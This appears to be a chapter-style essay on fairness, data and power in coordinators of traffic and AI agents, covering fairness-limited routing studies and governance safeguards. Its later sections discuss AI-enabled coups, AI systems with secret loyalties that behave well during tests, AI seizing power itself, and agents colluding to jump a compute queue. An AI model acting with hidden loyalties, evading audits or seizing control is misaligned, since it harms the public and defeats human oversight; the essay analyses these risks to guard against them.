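The planner in the price of anarchy minimises total cost and has no interests of its own. Real coordinators have owners, who may favour some agents over others or use the coordinator to gain money or power. Even a coordinator that tries only to minimise total cost can treat some agents badly, because the total doesn't reflect how the cost is divided among them.

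### The drivers on the slow road

When the planner splits drivers evenly between Pigou's two roads, nobody travels longer than under anarchy. But the drivers on the wide road save no time, and their trip takes twice as long as everyone else's.

With a small change to the example, the planner leaves some drivers much worse off than anarchy would. Roughgarden's *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* makes the wide road almost twice as slow as the narrow road is when everybody uses the narrow one. Suppose the wide road takes 114 minutes. Selfish drivers all choose the narrow road, and every trip takes 60 minutes. The planner moves 5% of the drivers onto the wide road, which shortens everyone else's trip to 57 minutes. Those 5% lose 54 minutes each so that the others can save three, and the average trip gets 9 seconds shorter. The price of anarchy is only 1.0025, because it compares average trip times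 and doesn't measure how much a few drivers lose.

*Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2007) proves that if travel times are polynomials of degree at most p with no negative coefficients, no driver in the optimum takes more than p + 1 times as long as another driver making the same trip. This is because, in the optimum, the sum of the travel time and the delay that one more driver causes others is the same on all routes in use, and this sum is always between 1 and p + 1 times the travel time. For example, if travel times are linear and the sum is 120 minutes, every route in use takes between 60 and 120 minutes. With travel times of degree 4, one driver could take up to five times as long as another.

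A planner could minimize the time of the slowest trip instead of the average time. The table assumes linear travel times, one origin and one destination, and gives the worst case for each arrangement except where it says "at best". The figures for the average and slowest trips are multiples of the lowest possible value.

| Arrangement | Average trip | Slowest trip | Slowest trip divided by fastest |
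|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortest slowest trip | 4/3 | 1 | 1 at best |
| Selfish equilibrium | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 |

At least one of the arrangements that make the slowest trip as short as possible gives every driver the same travel time, but others may not. On Pigou's roads, the slowest trip can't be shorter than an hour. Splitting the drivers evenly between the two roads achieves this, but half of them take an hour while the rest take 30 minutes.

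A planner who cares most about the slowest trip gets a better guarantee from selfish routing than from the social optimum. This guarantee fails in networks with several origins, where Correa and colleagues show that the slowest trip under selfish routing can be any number of times longer than necessary. Finding the arrangement in the middle row is NP-hard, while the other two are quick to compute.

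### Routing that limits the sacrifice

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, tested a compromise on models of real cities. Their planner minimises total travel time but may only send drivers on routes that, in the selfish equilibrium, would take at most a fixed percentage longer than the fastest route. The table shows the results with a limit of 2%. The last two columns give the largest gap in travel time between a driver and the fastest driver on the same trip, excluding the 1% of drivers with the largest gaps.

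| Network | Price of anarchy | Share of the possible saving kept | Gap in the optimum | Gap with the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 1.15 | 67% | 106% | 65% |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 1.09 | 68% | 56% | 30% |
| All of Berlin | 1.04 | 61% | 44% | 21% |
| Winnipeg | 1.02 | 94% | 21% | 12% |

The gaps are much larger than 2% because the planner's changes to the traffic alter the travel times. Still, few drivers lose much compared with the equilibrium. In Neukölln, 4.6% of drivers travel at least 10% longer in the optimum, but only 0.3% do with the limit.

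The limit has to be based on equilibrium travel times. When Jahn and colleagues based it on travel times on empty roads instead, any limit below 40% made Neukölln's traffic slower than under anarchy, because such limits ruled out routes that drivers need when roads are busy. Schulz (2006), in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, confirms in theory that limits based on equilibrium times give efficient and fair traffic.

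A planner can also use tolls to compromise between fairness and efficiency. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* by charging drivers only a fraction of the toll that would produce the optimum. On Pigou's roads, half the toll rate puts two thirds of the drivers on the narrow road. Their trip takes 40 minutes, the other drivers' trip takes an hour, and the average is 46.7 minutes instead of the optimal 45. The slow trip is 1.5 times as long as the fast one instead of twice as long, and the drivers keep 89% of the possible time saving. On six real road networks, Jalota and colleagues could halve the ratio of slow to fast trip times while adding at most 2% to total travel time.

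How much travel time a fairness limit adds depends on how the planner measures fairness. In *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the average trip time by the fastest, so that a single outlier can't dominate the measure. They prove that a limit on this ratio never adds more travel time than the same limit on the ratio of the slowest trip to the fastest. Suppose Pigou's wide road takes 90 minutes and the narrow road takes an hour when everybody uses it. In the optimum, a quarter of the drivers take the wide road and the rest spend 45 minutes on the narrow one, for an average of 56. If no trip may take more than 1.5 times as long as the fastest, the planner has to leave everybody on the narrow road. The planner can use the optimum if the same limit applies to the average trip instead.

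But the average can obscure the cases that make people object to optimal routing. In the example with the 114-minute road, one driver in twenty takes twice as long as the others, yet the average trip is only 1.05 times as long as the fastest. A planner who wants to protect small groups must also limit the slowest trip.

A coordinator can sometimes make trips fairer without increasing total travel time. Su and colleagues describe a trip through two copies of Pigou's roads, one after the other. The optimum puts half the traffic on each road both times. If the same people take the wide road twice, their trip takes two hours and everyone else's takes one. If everyone takes the wide road once, every trip takes 90 minutes, and the total is the same. A planner who routes the same commuters every day can alternate their routes in the same way. *Reconciling Selfish Routing with Social Good* (2017)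 adds that people who ask a device for directions care about how long the whole trip takes, so they may accept a route even if part of it is slower than it could be.

A company can ignore most of this if all its agents work for the company itself, but fairness matters once they serve different customers.

### Fast and slow learners

Agents can also end up with unequal results without a planner. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* simulated 200 commuters, half from each of two starting points, who learned from experience which route to take. In some runs, commuters from one starting point learned up to five times as fast as those from the other. On a version of Braess's network with the extra link, the faster learners had shorter trips, and this advantage lasted. Total travel time was about the same as when everybody learned at the same speed, so a measure of efficiency would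 not have shown the difference.

The researchers then modelled the Amsterdam metro before and after the North–South line opened in 2018, and with another possible line between West and Amstel. They counted both travel time and crowding as burdens on passengers.

| Network | Price of anarchy | Average cost per traveller | Extra cost for travellers from the west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 1.0 | 48.5 | 27.0 |
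| With the North–South line | 1.0 | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| With a West–Amstel line too | 1.0 | 33.2 | 4.5 |

These figures are for equilibrium, where each new line helps on average and narrows the gap. The results were less favourable when commuters were learning. Once the North–South line was open, travellers from the west stayed worse off than the equilibrium predicts if those from the east learned faster. With the further line, some combinations of learning speeds also kept total costs above the optimum.

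The researchers treat learning speed as a stand-in for wealth, citing evidence that people in poorer districts explore less. They assume this link in the simulation and don't test it. The link may be more direct among AI agents, because owners can pay for better agents. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect assistants to negotiate far more often than people could, so a small advantage in each deal could add up.

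### Fewer people who can refuse

An organisation that acts through people depends on their cooperation, because any of them can refuse an order, delay it or tell outsiders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems can do those jobs, a very small group could stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

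They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal. Or a few people could have sole access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power step by step.

A plot is more likely to be exposed if it needs more people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who helps to carry it out has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 63% if the plot needs 100 people and 3% if it needs three.

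One objection is that developers could train AI agents to refuse unlawful orders. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so a whole workforce might refuse at once, which human staff rarely do. But if one copy obeys, the others probably will too, and the training would fail if the agents had a secret loyalty. Opponents of a coup would also have AI agents, which could help them discover and resist it. This is a good reply to the first danger if many people have access to strong models, but not to the third, where access is the problem. AI systems also still rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, though this protection weakens as robots improve.

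Others doubt that the leader of such a coup would stay in charge. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter grants that if AI systems seized a country at someone's request and then handed it to that person, this would be some evidence that they do what people want. But the commenter thinks an attempted coup would also make it very easy for disloyal AI systems to take power themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and would have few people left to control them. If so, this is another reason to worry about concentrated control.

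The argument is about AI systems that can replace an army or a civil service, so it has little bearing on an orchestrator that runs twenty coding agents. A company that coordinates its own agents still has to deal with customers, competitors and courts, although it may have fewer employees who could report wrongdoing. If one body coordinated everyone's agents, those outside checks would weaken too, because competitors and perhaps courts would depend on agents it directs.

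The efficiency argument is also weaker for a universal coordinator. A company can stop its own robots from blocking one another on its own, so a universal coordinator would add only the savings from keeping agents with different owners out of each other's way. Tolls on the roads or servers they share could achieve much of that.

### What a coordinator learns about its agents

To compute the optimum, a traffic coordinator has to know where everybody is going. If drivers value their time differently, it also has to know how much a fast trip is worth to each of them. It can also use this information to set each driver's toll. Suppose a fast trip is worth 15 dollars to one driver and the toll is 10 dollars for everyone. The driver keeps a benefit of 5 dollars. A coordinator that knows what the trip is worth can charge this driver 15 dollars and keep the whole benefit. The traffic is the same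 in both cases, so the price of anarchy doesn't change.

A coordinator that also sells goods or runs its own fleet could learn from a competitor's requests where that competitor is expanding. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder form of this risk, in which an agent uses what it knows about the other side's limits to get the best possible deal for itself.

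Hayek argued that no centre can gather all the relevant knowledge. That limit gives some protection against a coordinator misusing data, but less if agents report everything they do. Tolls reveal less than central routing because the operator needs to know only the total traffic on each road. An owner who fears misuse of the data therefore has a reason to prefer tolls, even where central routing would be slightly more efficient.

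Markets can collect the same information in one place. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot that offers a nearby robot money to do a job. The second robot pays an online agent, which knows where many other robots are, to tell it whether the price is fair. Both robots also trade their sensor data with this agent. The agent therefore knows nearly as much about the system as a central planner would, though nobody appointed it as a coordinator, and it could profit from misleading its customers.

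### Power without a coordinator

Removing the coordinator doesn't ensure that power is spread out. Thousands of independent owners may run their agents on one company's model, which exposes them to shared failures and lets that company change how all the agents behave with a single update. If the agents trade on one platform, its owner can raise fees or decide whose offers appear first.

A few agents can also gain control by themselves. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee for a guaranteed place in the queue. Two agents could end up moving each other forward and delaying the rest, even if they never explicitly agreed to do so. Across their experiments, telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough if the rules still rewarded unfair behaviour.

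In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues give another reason to govern the whole market. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", human-level general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. If the hypothesis is right, testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly warns that agents may be unsafe together even if each follows its rules.

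In both papers, Tomašev and his colleagues propose markets partly sealed off from the human economy, with audits, records of each agent's reputation, and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that agents could trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. It cites the flash crash of 2010 as a warning, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Verifiable credentials would help agents decide whom to trust. Governments or communities could also reward agents for working towards a shared goal, which Tomašev and his colleagues call a mission economy.

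These proposals need their own authorities to issue the currency, choose the mission and limit how much agents trade with the outside world. That limit is especially hard to set because no single actor controls this trade, so owners and governments would have to agree on it. Without an agreement, Tomašev and colleagues expect a large, open agent economy to emerge by accident.

### What the safeguards cost

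Publishing a coordinator's objective adds almost no travel time and lets people object if the objective ignores them. However, owners can use it to cheat. If the coordinator promises the fast road to urgent trips, owners will report that all their trips are urgent. Tolls make such claims expensive, but they favour people with more money.

Letting people leave the plan can eliminate the entire saving. If Pigou's commuters could ignore their assignments and still use the narrow road, they would all end up on it. A more practical rule is that nobody may do worse than under anarchy. On Pigou's original roads this rule adds no travel time, since the slowest trip takes an hour with or without coordination. With the 114-minute road, it would add 9 seconds to the average trip, and with the 90-minute road nearly four minutes. The rule gets harder to apply over time, because after years of coordination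 nobody knows how long trips would take without it.

People could also switch to another coordinator. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But rivalry has a drawback, which Pigou's roads illustrate. Suppose several coordinators each route an equal share of the drivers and care only about their own. Each then takes into account the delay its drivers cause one another, but not the delay they cause everyone else.

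| Rival coordinators | Drivers on the narrow road | Average trip | Share of the possible saving kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 minutes | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes | 89% |
| 3 | 75% | 48.8 minutes | 75% |
| 10 | 91% | 55.0 minutes | 33% |

With n coordinators, the share of the benefit that remains is 4n/(n + 1)². Two or three competing coordinators therefore keep most of the benefit while giving drivers an alternative, which seems worthwhile on roads like these. However, each has to pay for its own system, and so few competitors could collude. Drivers also need to be able to switch. If an agent's reputation exists only in one platform's records, its owner has to start again elsewhere, so credentials that work on every platform would make it easier to leave.

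An outside audit can check whether a coordinator does what it claims. This is fairly simple for road traffic, because an auditor with the traffic data can compute the optimum and compare the coordinator's routing with it. But the auditor then holds the same sensitive data as the coordinator and also needs supervision. Secret loyalties are harder to find, since a disloyal system would behave well during tests. Davidson and colleagues still want AI developers to audit for such loyalties, and they also want rules against helping anyone seize power.

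The other agents in a team are poor auditors of its coordinator. When Huang and colleagues gave one agent a sign of authority, the others dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position. An auditor therefore has to be independent of the coordinator, which adds fees and delays. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* raises the problem that certification can penalise those who comply. Unless every operator has to pass the same audits, careful operators may lose business to cheaper ones that skip them.
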